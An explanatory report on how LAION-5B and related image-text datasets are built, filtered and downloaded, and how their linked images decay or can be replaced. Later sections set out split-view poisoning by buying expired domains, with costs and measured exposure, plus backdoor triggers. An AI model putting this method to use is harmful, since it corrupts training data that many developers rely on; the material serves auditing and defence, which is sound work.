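# Web-scale image datasets such as LAION-5B: poisoning, provenance and auditing

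## How LAION-5B and similar datasets are built and downloaded

LAION-5B is a public dataset of 5.85 billion pairs, each consisting of an image and the text attached to it. It is meant for training artificial intelligence models that connect pictures with language, such as those that generate a picture from a written description or sort and search pictures by what they show. The non-profit research organisation LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) released it in March 2022, when the comparable collections belonged to companies that did not share them. OpenAI, for instance, had published its model CLIP but not the 400 million pairs used to train it. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) present the dataset as a way for outsiders to train such models and study what goes into them.

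Programs collected the data in LAION-5B, and nobody has looked through all of it, which would take about 185 years at one second per image. LAION publishes the dataset as an index, a table of image links, captions and metadata (data about each image, such as its size). The index doesn't include the images, so anyone who wants them must download them from the websites that host them.

Developers used the dataset widely, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still names the LAION family as the most common data source for community versions of CLIP. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAION withdrew the original release in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which is illegal to possess in most countries) among the linked images, and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B,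 in August 2024. This section describes how the 2022 release was built.

### From a web page to a candidate pair

One of the LAION-5B entries that Schuhmann and colleagues print is a picture captioned "Green Apple Chair". Suppose it comes from a furniture shop's website. The page displays the photograph with an image tag, HTML code that gives the address of the image file. The tag may also hold alt text, a short description for when a browser cannot show the picture. Screen readers read this text aloud to visually impaired visitors, and search engines use it to classify the page. Whoever wrote "Green Apple Chair" probably did so for one of these uses, not to train a model.

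Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008, saves the pages it crawls in a public archive. It publishes a new snapshot about once a month; in 2022 a snapshot held around 300 tebibytes of data for some 3 billion pages. LAION started from the metadata files that accompany the pages, and its programs extracted every image tag that had alt text. At this stage the curator (the person or body that collects, filters and publishes a dataset) has each image's address and caption, but not the image itself. A language detector then sorted the captions into English, other languages and undetermined.

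Next, LAION downloaded the images. According to *LAION-5B*, the announcement on LAION's website (Beaumont, 2022), about 300 cheap rented machines worked in parallel, each processing a batch of 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. Each batch was a random sample, so that no website received too many requests at once. At that speed, 50 billion links take roughly four to six months, which is consistent with the collection period that Schuhmann and colleagues give, September 2021 to January 2022. The photograph of the chair was therefore downloaded as it looked on one day in that period. LAION did not keep the raw data.

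LAION first dropped captions of fewer than five characters, image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, images so large they might crash the software, and repeated addresses. Checking for repeated addresses is a weak test for duplicates because it misses copies of the same photograph at different addresses, and Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates remain.

### Filtering with CLIP

Alt text often describes the image poorly. It may be a string of keywords for search engines, a product number, or text unrelated to the picture. The main filter therefore measures how well the image and caption match, using CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). CLIP has two parts, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. In ViT-B/32, the version LAION used, the list has 512 numbers. OpenAI trained both parts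 so that an image's embedding would be similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other images' captions.

"Similar" has an exact meaning here. For an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v*, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Dividing by the product of their vector lengths leaves a measure of direction alone, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 divided by 25, or 0.96.

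For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues removed all English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28. For the other captions, they used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. This filtering removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left just under 6 billion. For LAION's earlier, smaller dataset, described in *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) used a stricter threshold of 0.3. People at LAION chose the thresholds for both datasets by looking at samples.

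A value of 0.28 is geometrically low for a match, since the two embeddings are about 74 degrees apart, but it is useful only for ranking pairs against one another. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that ViT-B/32, the only suitable model available when they began, probably let through more weakly related pairs than a larger CLIP would have, and rejected some good ones. They also note that filtering with CLIP introduces its biases into the dataset. Those biases can then spread further, because the filtered pairs are often used to train the next CLIP. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes this sequence step by step.

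The CLIP score measures only how well an image matches its caption, so a private or stolen photograph with an accurate caption scores well. In a separate step, LAION used CLIP embeddings to look for illegal content. It also ran classifiers for pornographic and other inappropriate images, but it mostly tagged the images they flagged and left users to decide whether to exclude them.

### What the index contains

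The pairs that survive go into the index. Each row describes one pair, and the columns, as Beaumont and Schuhmann and colleagues list them, are these:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| identifier | a 64-bit whole number |
| URL | the web address of the image |
| TEXT | the caption, i.e. the alt text |
| WIDTH, HEIGHT | the size of the image in pixels |
| LANGUAGE | the detected language (only in the multilingual part) |
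| similarity | the cosine similarity of image and caption |
| pwatermark | estimated probability that the image bears a watermark |
| punsafe | estimated probability that the image is unsafe, chiefly in the sense of sexual content |

The row for the chair would contain the image's address, its three-word caption, its width and height, and three scores. It would not include the photographer's name or the terms of use. The index of LAION-400M had a field for the type of Creative Commons licence, where one applied, but the published column list of LAION-5B includes no such field.

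The scores in a row come from two separate downloads of the image. LAION calculated the similarity score during the original collection. It later downloaded the selected images again, computed new embeddings with a larger CLIP model, and derived the watermark and safety scores from those embeddings. If the shop had replaced its photograph between the two downloads, the row would combine a similarity score for the old picture with a safety score for the new one.

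LAION divides the index into three parts by language. LAION-2B-en has 2.32 billion pairs with English captions. LAION-2B-multi has 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, most often Russian (10.6%), French (7.4%) and German (6.6%). LAION-1B-nolang has the remaining 1.27 billion, whose captions are often names of products or places.

### Related datasets and their sizes

LAION-5B is one of a series of datasets built from alt text, with others before and after it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which studies attacks on such datasets, lists the sizes of several.

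| Dataset | Year | Pairs | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | Carlini and colleagues |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 413 million | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | Carlini and colleagues |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| DataComp CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion | Gadre and colleagues |

The counts in the table are approximate. Carlini and colleagues, for example, give 408 million for LAION-400M. Even so, the largest dataset is nearly 4,000 times the size of the smallest, and they were released only five years apart.

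Unlike LAION-5B, CommonPool was built for a competition, which Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) describe in *DataComp*. Everyone trains the same model in the same way, and entrants compete by choosing the training data. Because selection is the entrants' task, the curators provided CLIP scores for every pair but did not use them to remove any.

Their account also gives a clearer view than LAION's of how much falls away before any such filter. From Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022 they extracted about 88 billion different combinations of address and caption. They tried to download some 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion, or 42%. Classifiers for explicit images and offensive text removed about 19% of these. After the removal of images that closely resembled the competition's test pictures, 13.1 billion were left, and a random draw brought the number to 12.8 billion. (LAION's own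 estimate of unsafe images is around 3%, but the two figures are not comparable. Beaumont counted images that scored above 0.5 on LAION's classifier, while Gadre and colleagues set the bar at 0.1 and checked the captions as well.)

CommonPool's index is also more detailed. It includes each image's address, caption and dimensions, along with CLIP embeddings from two models, the position of every detected face, and a fingerprint of the image file.

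### Why the curators publish links

Both LAION and the makers of CommonPool had the images on their machines at some point and could in principle have distributed them. Carlini and colleagues cite storage, copyright and privacy as reasons why curators generally do not.

The links and captions of LAION-5B take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive, but Carlini and colleagues put the images at several hundred terabytes. Schuhmann and colleagues say that they cannot offer an archive of the images because of their size.

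LAION releases the index under a Creative Commons licence (CC-BY 4.0) that allows almost any use, but the licence covers only the index, and the images remain under whatever copyright they had. Publishing links lets a curator share the index it owns without distributing the images. LAION (2023) relied on this distinction when it withdrew the dataset, describing its datasets as links to the public web "with no images".

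The privacy argument is that a person who finds their own picture in the dataset can ask the website to delete it, which breaks the dataset's link. This keeps the picture out of later downloads but doesn't remove copies already made.

### Downloading the images

A team that wants to train on LAION-5B must therefore crawl the web again, using a downloader that requests each address in the index and stores what comes back. The usual downloader is img2dataset, which LAION developed alongside LAION-400M. It also shrinks the images and packs them with their captions into large archive files that a training program can read quickly. By Beaumont's figures, one computer with a fast connection fetches 100 million images in 20 hours, and ten can download all of LAION-5B in a week. Carlini and colleagues monitored requests to some of the web addresses listed in such datasets and found that 77% of the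 traffic carried a browser signature written into img2dataset's code.

The result is a local copy, meaning the images that one team obtained by running a downloader at a particular time. Two local copies of the same dataset are seldom identical, because between downloads some links die and others start to return a different picture. The download settings can also differ. For example, the download script for CommonPool blurs detected faces by default, but the user can switch this off. Two models reported as trained on "LAION-5B", or on "CommonPool", may therefore have been trained on different images, even though the index was the same.

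### Poisoning, backdoors and hashes

Most such differences are accidental, but someone can also cause them on purpose. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how a model trained on it behaves. One possible aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour learned from the training data that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a model with a backdoor might label photographs correctly except when they have a certain small yellow square in the corner, which makes it give whatever label the attacker chose.

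Detecting whether an image has changed since the curator saw it requires a record of the original, usually a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single byte of the file changes, so it reveals every alteration, but it also changes when a website has only resized a picture or saved it in another format. A perceptual hash is meant to stay nearly the same under such harmless changes, but Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter an image in a way that preserves its perceptual hash.

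COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, and CommonPool includes cryptographic (SHA-256) hashes. One version of LAION-5B's index also includes a hash, but LAION computed it from the URL and caption, so it stays the same even if the image at that URL changes.

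## How one dataset reaches many models

An altered, illegal or private image in LAION-5B can affect models whose developers never downloaded the full dataset. A model can depend on an index in four ways, and many models combine several.

The simplest way to use LAION-5B is to run a downloader on its index, or on one of its language parts, and train on the local copy. In *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) name three well-known models that used LAION-5B or its English part: OpenCLIP, a family of open CLIP models; KOSMOS-1, a Microsoft model that handles text and images; and Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

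A team that wants only large or attractive pictures can instead train on a subset, a shorter index made by filtering the full one. A harmful row is just as harmful in the subset, unless the filter happens to remove it.

Some teams use the dataset only indirectly. They take a model already trained on it and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of their own. Developers have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to generate anime characters, medical images and music. A fine-tuned model keeps much of what the original learned, which can include a backdoor.

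A curator can also use a model trained on one dataset to filter the next. The new dataset may contain none of the old images, but the old data still influences which images the filter keeps.

### From LAION-2B-en to Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. A team led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser trained the first versions in 2022, with computing time from the company Stability AI. Rombach and Esser list the training stages in the model card, *Stable Diffusion*, on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Each training step adjusts the model using one batch of image-caption pairs.

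| Version | Continues from | Steps and image size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1 | random starting values | 237,000 at 256×256 pixels | LAION-2B-en |
| | | then 194,000 at 512×512 | LAION-High-Resolution: 170 million pairs with images of at least 1024×1024 |
| v1-2 | v1-1 | 515,000 at 512×512 | "laion-improved-aesthetics", a subset of LAION-2B-en |
| v1-3 | v1-2 | 195,000 at 512×512 | the same subset |
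| v1-4 | v1-2 | 225,000 at 512×512 | LAION-Aesthetics V2 5+ |

(The card has two entries for v1-4. The other one repeats the details of v1-3, probably by mistake.)

The aesthetics subsets depend on a score that is not in the LAION-5B index. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains that LAION trained a small model, the Aesthetics Predictor, to estimate how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" About 600 million English pairs, roughly a quarter of the total, scored 5 or higher, 12 million reached 6, and 625,000 reached 6.5. LAION gave the collection to Rombach and Esser's team, which used the pairs scoring 5 or higher. For "laion-improved-aesthetics", the team also required images of at least 512×512 pixels and an estimated watermark probability below 0.5.

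If LAION's language detector classed the caption "Green Apple Chair" as English, the photograph with that caption belongs to LAION-2B-en, and the training program could draw it during the first 237,000 steps. If the photograph measures 1,200×1,200 pixels, it is also in LAION-High-Resolution. If it has an aesthetic score of 5.2 and no watermark, it is also in both aesthetics subsets. If all three conditions hold, a single row in the index would have made the photograph available at four stages of the training that led to v1-4.

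Stricter filtering at a later training stage does not undo earlier training. If the photograph had scored 4.6, neither aesthetics subset would include it, but v1-4 would still derive from a model that may have trained on it.

### Evidence that models pick up patterns from the data

Material in the training data matters only if models learn from it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models associate men and women with the same words that accompany pictures of them in the data.

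LAION-400M has no labels for the people in its images, so the team had to create them to answer this. A detection program marked 276.8 million people. The team discarded those less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images. Three existing vision-language models then labelled the apparent gender in a sample of 3 million cut-outs. The team selected 100,000 of these, nearly all cases where the three models agreed, and used most of them to train a classifier for the whole dataset. The classifier matched the agreed label in 97.2% of held-out examples and reached 95% and 90% on two other annotated datasets. Its categories (male, female, mixed and unclear) describe how a person looks, not how that person identifies.

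Girrbach and colleagues took several thousand words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For each word, they collected the images whose captions contain it and which show only men or only women. They measured bias in the data as the share of these images that show women, so if 300 of 1,000 "sailor" images showed women, the value would be 0.3.

For a CLIP model, the corresponding measure compares the embedding of the word, *c*, with the embeddings of a set of images of women, *F*, and a set of images of men, *M*:

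$$d(c)=\frac{\bar{s}_F-\bar{s}_M}{\sigma}$$

The two terms in the numerator are the word's average cosine similarity to the images of women and to the images of men. The denominator, σ, is the standard deviation of the word's similarities to all the images in both sets, which puts all words on a common scale. A positive value means the model places the word closer to the images of women. For Stable Diffusion, the team generated up to 500 pictures per word, aiming for 100 that showed a single man or woman, and calculated the share of women.

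They then fitted a straight line to predict model bias from data bias. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the line explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variance across 2,261 words, depending on which photographs they used as *F* and *M*. The figure was highest when the photographs came from LAION-400M itself. For Stable Diffusion v1-1 and v1-4, the figures were 64% and 63%.

These percentages describe differences between words. How often women appear in the images captioned with each word predicts about two thirds of the variation in how strongly the model links those words to women. This doesn't show that the dataset causes two thirds of the model's bias, because Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain a model on altered data to see whether its associations changed, and other web data probably pairs many of the same words with the same genders.

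This objection applies more strongly to the Stable Diffusion result. The model's developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, but the data measurements come from LAION-400M, which Girrbach and colleagues expected to be similar. Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, so some of its associations may come from OpenAI's unpublished training data.

The same annotations show patterns by apparent race or ethnicity. Among images whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words, the share of people labelled Middle Eastern is about three times their share in the whole dataset. It is still unclear whether models learn such patterns, because the captions included too few examples with people not labelled white, and the team's results on race were inconclusive.

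### One filter behind many datasets

The Aesthetics Predictor is a small program that has had wide influence. It multiplies each number in an image's CLIP embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Schuhmann writes that some more complex versions predicted the ratings slightly better, but LAION kept the simple one because its ranking of LAION-5B images looked best to them.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced whose ratings the weights reflect in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography competition website, whose members rated them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were computer-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of those ratings. The remaining 6% were images from LAION-5B, mostly logos, rated by 18 volunteers. An early version of Stable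 Diffusion produced some of the generated pictures, so ratings of its output helped select the training images for its successors.

Taylor and colleagues also examined which images score 6.5 or higher. In the LAION-Aesthetics index, images whose captions mention women reach this threshold more often than chance would predict, and images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people reach it less often. They then scored two art collections. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 reached 6.5, and none of these showed African, Islamic or Egyptian art. In a collection of mostly modern Western art, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, reached the threshold, but only one of 762 by Picasso did.

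Researchers often fine-tune image generators on pictures that score above 6.5, but the threshold for early Stable Diffusion was 5. Taylor and colleagues report median scores below 5 in 15 of the museum's 19 departments, so that threshold would remove more than half of the images in each of the 15. These departments include Asian Art (median 4.93), Islamic Art (4.56) and Greek and Roman Art (4.29).

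Taylor and colleagues interpret the results as a preference for Western and Japanese art. The museum data only partly supports this, because the predictor also gives flat, realistic pictures higher scores than photographs of objects. That alone could explain the low scores for Greek vases and European sculpture. Either way, the threshold removes large parts of the museum's collection.

The filter is used well beyond LAION's own subsets. According to Taylor and colleagues, companies have used it to select images for internal datasets, and researchers use it to judge generated pictures, including in experiments on data poisoning. *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde* (Thoukydidis and hlky, 2023) reports that hlky retrained the predictor on embeddings from a larger CLIP model, using the same rating datasets as before. A version built on a newer CLIP model can therefore still reflect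 the same raters' taste.

### Newer datasets built from the same links

Researchers continued to build on LAION-5B after LAION withdrew the original version in 2023. For *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues started from the English part of Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version. They kept images at least 1,024 pixels wide and high, excluding very elongated ones, which left 39.1 million. They then removed images that had an aesthetics score of 4.73 or lower, were too dark or too bright, or contained small or illegible text, leaving about 19 million.

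A vision-language model wrote a new caption for each image, with separate sentences for subject, setting, style and camera angle. Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned two generators on the recaptioned images. One was Stable Diffusion 2, which had already been trained on LAION data, so an image may have influenced it twice, first with its alt text and then with the generated caption. Replacing the alt text removes any errors in it but leaves the image in the training data.

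In *MONET* (2026), Aubin, Quintana and colleagues combined several existing collections into a dataset of 103.8 million pairs and trained a new image generator on it alone. LAION-2B-en supplied 46.3 million of the images, or 45%, and COYO-700M another 18.5 million. Both come from Common Crawl. Aubin and colleagues left out DataComp-1B, a filtered subset of CommonPool, because it overlaps heavily with LAION and COYO. They also removed 1.29 million LAION images that do not appear in the cleaned Re-LAION index.

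For MONET's LAION and COYO images, Aubin and colleagues required an aesthetics score of at least 5 and a minimum resolution of 512×512. Rombach and Esser's team set almost the same conditions for Stable Diffusion v1-2. Most of the LAION images in MONET were therefore probably available to that model too, although some links may have returned different pictures to the two teams.

About 13% of the pictures in MONET came from three image generators. If any of those generators was trained on LAION data, MONET depends on LAION through that generator's pictures as well as through LAION's image links.

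CommonPool is another possible source of repeated exposure. Its curators acknowledge that it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, according to Hong and colleagues, who audited it for private information. Hugging Face had recorded 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool and smaller subsets, with half a million in October 2024 alone. Downloads do not measure how many teams trained models, because one person can download the same files many times. The curators meant CommonPool for academic research, but the licence on the index permits commercial use, and several people asking questions on the project's GitHub page said they were downloading it for a company.

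In August 2026, LAION and several research institutes extended the design to video. Hochlehnert and colleagues extracted 4.7 billion candidate links from Common Crawl and published the 1.3 billion that lead to YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion as the index of the LAION Big Video Dataset. They tried to download 130 million of the videos and obtained about 80 million, totaling 13.5 million hours.

Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues added no safety filter when collecting links for the LAION Big Video Dataset because they reasoned that the three platforms moderate their content. Since 97.1% of the downloaded videos come from YouTube, the dataset relies mainly on one company's moderation. The team also extracted 300 million still frames from the videos, captioned them with a vision-language model and showed that they can be used to train CLIP. According to the project page, *LAION Big Video Dataset*,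 the terms allow research but not commercial use.

### How much different models really share

Local copies of the same index differ, though not always by much. Girrbach and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M in September 2022, the year after its release, and still obtained 90.7% of the image-text pairs. If a harmful image appears at a link for only a few weeks, only people who download from that link during those weeks will get it.

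Filtering makes the datasets differ further. MONET contains only about one in 45 of the images in LAION-2B-en, so a randomly chosen image from that index is unlikely to reach a model trained on MONET. But the filters have much in common, and a large picture with a high aesthetics score is far more likely to pass all of them than a small product photograph. Models trained on different subsets therefore probably share more large, high-scoring images than small product photographs.

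Some newer releases also provide copies of the material, so all users receive the same data whenever they download it. Aubin and colleagues supply each MONET image in a compressed form that a generator can train on directly, and Hochlehnert and colleagues offer research institutions the downloaded videos as well as the links. Later changes at the original links cannot affect people who use these copies, but any harmful item already in the curator's copy reaches all of them.

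It is hard to establish which commercial models depend on a given dataset because few developers now publish their training data. Hong and colleagues list Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen among the generators whose developers disclosed using LAION data. Taylor and colleagues report that by 2024, the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large listed only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". They suggest that lawsuits and criticism may have made developers more secretive.

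This silence could mean continued use of LAION's links, a fresh crawl of the same websites, or licensed pictures. A fresh crawl could collect many of the same images without using LAION's index. LAION-5B may also make up only a small share of the largest private collections. Hochlehnert and colleagues put those at 100 billion pairs or more, so all of LAION-5B would be less than 6% of such a collection.

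## How images can change after a dataset is published

The address and caption of each image stay the same once an index is published, but the website's owner can still delete or replace the picture. Most of these changes are harmless. However, whoever controls an address decides what later downloaders receive, and Carlini and colleagues found that anyone could buy this control cheaply.

### Link decay and harmless changes

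The most common change is that a link stops working. Girrbach and colleagues lost about one in ten LAION-400M pairs within a year of the dataset's release. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that about 10% of the LAION links they tried were dead (*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, 2023).

CommonPool's curators had downloaded every image in its index by the time they released it in 2023. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues tried a sample of the links, and about 2.7 million (21.4%) failed. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports obtaining 282.9 million images from 371.8 million links in the DataComp datasets, so 23.9% failed. These figures come from different samples and download settings, so they do not give a yearly rate of decay. A failed request also doesn't prove that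 the image is gone, because some websites block downloaders or respond too slowly.

A link that returns a different file can add new content to a dataset, while a dead link only removes a pair. The best measurement of such changes comes from Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), because Carlini and colleagues had the original images from a 2018 download. When they requested the same 3.3 million addresses in 2023, 2.9 million still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of the files were identical to the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, though many may only have been resized or saved in another format.

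Both kinds of change make it harder to prove what a model trained on. Dubiński and colleagues studied membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular image was in its training data. They point out that someone may have edited or deleted the content behind a link since the curator collected the link. A row for the "Green Apple Chair" photograph therefore shows that LAION's programs once found it at that address, but not that the team training Stable Diffusion received the same photograph.

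Curators can avoid this problem by distributing copies of the images instead of links, as MONET's curators do. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers also distribute copies, because others can change links on the open web. They can do so because they believe the images are in the public domain. If they have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million to keep the dataset's overall composition nearly the same.

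### Split-view poisoning

Split-view poisoning exploits the time between collection and download. The curator retrieves an image from a web address and publishes the address with a caption. Someone who downloads the dataset months or years later requests the same address and may receive a different image. In an attack, someone has replaced the original image with one of their choosing, so the curator and the downloader have different views of the same row in the dataset.

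In the threat model that Carlini and colleagues use, the attacker controls only what some of the links return. The attacker cannot edit the index, change a caption or break into the computers of the curator or the team training the model. The curator publishes an honest index, and the downloader fetches exactly the links it lists. Because the index is public, the attacker can search it for links with useful captions.

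Someone can gain control of image addresses in a published dataset by registering expired domains. A domain is the name of a website, such as example.com, and its owner rents it, usually by the year. If the owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner then decides what to return for every address under it, including the addresses of pictures from the previous owner's site.

Suppose a furniture shop closes and lets its domain lapse. LAION-5B still lists the address of the shop's chair photograph, with the caption "Green Apple Chair". If someone registers the domain and puts a photograph of a politician at that address, every team that downloads the dataset afterwards will store the politician's face with the chair's caption. The download software will report no error, because the address still returns a valid image.

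The scores in the row were calculated from the original image of the chair, so a team that selects rows by score would not notice the swap unless it recalculated the scores on the files it downloaded.

The captions are fixed, so an attacker can replace an image but not its caption. To make a model associate a picture with the word "apple", the attacker needs expired domains that hosted images with "apple" in their captions. This is a weak limit in a dataset with hundreds of millions of captions. Carlini and colleagues found enough suitable captions on purchasable domains to test attacks with 1,000 replaced images each, and most of the attacks succeeded.

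The paper's peer reviewers for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so exposes no flaw in the checks themselves. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked such checks, and that three more datasets without them had appeared since the first version of the paper. The objection is a fair judgment of the attack's technical novelty, but the datasets were still exposed, and the extent of that exposure has to be measured.

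### What an attacker could buy

To find expired domains, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domain names in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found that the name did not exist. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar (a company that sells domain names) offered it for sale, and left out names held by resellers, which are often slow and expensive to buy.

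The table shows the seven image-text datasets. The percentages come from the 2024 version of the paper, which uses domain prices from July 2023. Each image count is the percentage multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Share on expired domains | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 0.29% | 6.7 million | at least 230,000 |
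| LAION-2B-multi | 0.55% | 12.5 million | at least 450,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 0.37% | 4.7 million | at least 250,000 |
| COYO-700M | 1.51% | 11.3 million | at least 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 0.71% | 2.9 million | at least 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 1.19% | 140,000 | at least 14,000 |
| CC3M | 1.04% | 34,000 | at least 2,600 |

The three parts of LAION-5B together had about 24 million images on expired domains, or 0.4% of the dataset. The figures in the last column are much lower because they include only images on the domains that $1,000 would buy, starting with those that hosted the most images per dollar.

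An attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for at most $60 a year, and would have to renew the domains each year to keep control. The paper's main text applies this limit to every dataset studied, but the caption of its cost graph has only "often" $60 or less. The limit is therefore best supported for LAION-400M and COYO-700M, the two datasets named in the abstract.

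Carlini and colleagues used COYO-700M to check whether a dataset is safe when it is first released. Its curators released it on 30 August 2022, during the study. That same day, the team found that domains costing less than $1,000 in total hosted 0.1% of the images, or about 750,000. The curators had spent nearly a year collecting the data, and the domains of some websites they visited early on had expired before the release.

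Older datasets generally had a larger share of images on expired domains. PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, had 6.48%, while three web datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had between 0.09% and 0.24%. Age isn't the only factor, though, since COYO-700M had a higher share than CC3M, which is four years older.

Buying an expired domain is only one way to gain control of images that a dataset lists. An attacker could also hack a website that is still running, buy a domain from a reseller, or already own a listed website. The measured shares of expired domains therefore understate how many images someone could deliberately replace. They also describe only one period, and since then people have probably bought some of those domains and other domains have probably expired.

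### How many downloads were exposed

An attacker would gain little by buying the domains if everyone who wanted LAION-400M already had a local copy, so Carlini and colleagues measured how often people were still downloading each dataset.

The researchers bought six expired domains for each of the ten datasets: the three that had hosted the most images and three chosen at random. Their server answered every image request with "not found" and logged the time, the full URL requested, the request headers and a hash of the sender's IP address. These domains would have returned no images anyway, so the study did not alter anyone's dataset.

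The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers and other visitors. To recognise someone downloading a particular dataset, Carlini and colleagues applied two rules to the requests from each IP address within a period of time:

- **Recall:** the address requested at least 90% of the dataset's links on the purchased domains, including at least one link on each of the six.
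- **Precision:** at least 50% of its requests to those domains were for links in the dataset.

A search engine's crawler might visit one of the domains and follow a few old links, but it probably wouldn't request nearly all the listed images on six unrelated websites. For CC3M, the server logged 51,000 image requests a month from 2,401 IP addresses. The precision rule alone left 2,007 addresses, the recall rule alone left 70, and both together left 64. Those 64 addresses made 28,000 of the monthly requests.

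The order of the requests supports the interpretation that they came from people downloading the dataset. The rows in an index are in random order, yet most of the suspected downloaders requested the links in that same order, which someone without the index would have no reason to do. Some went through an entire dataset within hours and others took weeks, so even a short takeover could overlap with a slow download.

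The rules probably miss many downloads. A download fails the recall rule if it is split across several machines with different IP addresses or covers only a subset of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues saw many partial downloads of the largest datasets, which are mainly used as sources for smaller ones such as LAION-Aesthetics.

They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker with the same domains could have poisoned. The 2024 version of the paper gives two different periods for this number. The method section has the server running for twelve months from August 2022, but the results refer to "the six months we tracked data". The 2023 version gives six months in both places and already includes the figure of over 800. In the abstract for his talk *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini also says that he could have poisoned the data of anyone who had used LAION-400M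 "in the last six months". The 800 downloads therefore almost certainly belong to the first six months, and the later version has an updated method but the original result.

The monthly figures are consistent with this. The minimums for the ten datasets add up to 115 downloads a month, or 690 in six months and 1,380 in twelve. The two Conceptual Captions datasets account for more than half of these downloads. LAION-400M had at least 10 a month, and the three parts of LAION-5B had at least 7, 4 and 2. Nobody knows how many of these downloads led to a trained model, or how many were repeat attempts by the same team.

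### The search for real attacks

Anyone could have carried out this attack for years before Carlini and colleagues described it, so they looked for signs that somebody had. They searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release. Public registration records show when someone last bought a domain.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a search of CC3M, another web-scraped image dataset, for domains whose registration had lapsed and whose images had changed since the dataset was published. The search covered domains that hosted more than ten images. When the images were compared by visual similarity, only one domain met both conditions. It belonged to a domain squatter, someone who registers names in the hope of reselling them, and returned an advertisement in place of every image. A byte-for-byte comparison flagged two more, but in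 both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse for a while and had saved the images in a new format.

Anyone who downloaded CC3M at that time received the advertisement paired with the captions of unrelated photographs. The effect was similar to that of an attack on the dataset, although it wasn't one, because a training program processes an advertisement the same way as a picture chosen deliberately by an attacker.

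The original LAION-400M files no longer existed, so the team compared CLIP embeddings from the November 2021 release with embeddings of images they downloaded in April and August 2022. They counted an image as modified if the cosine similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99. 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million, about 45% of the dataset, by August. Three quarters of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one modified image. The team examined a random sample of a few thousand domains and the 700 with the most modified images, and found none that looked malicious.

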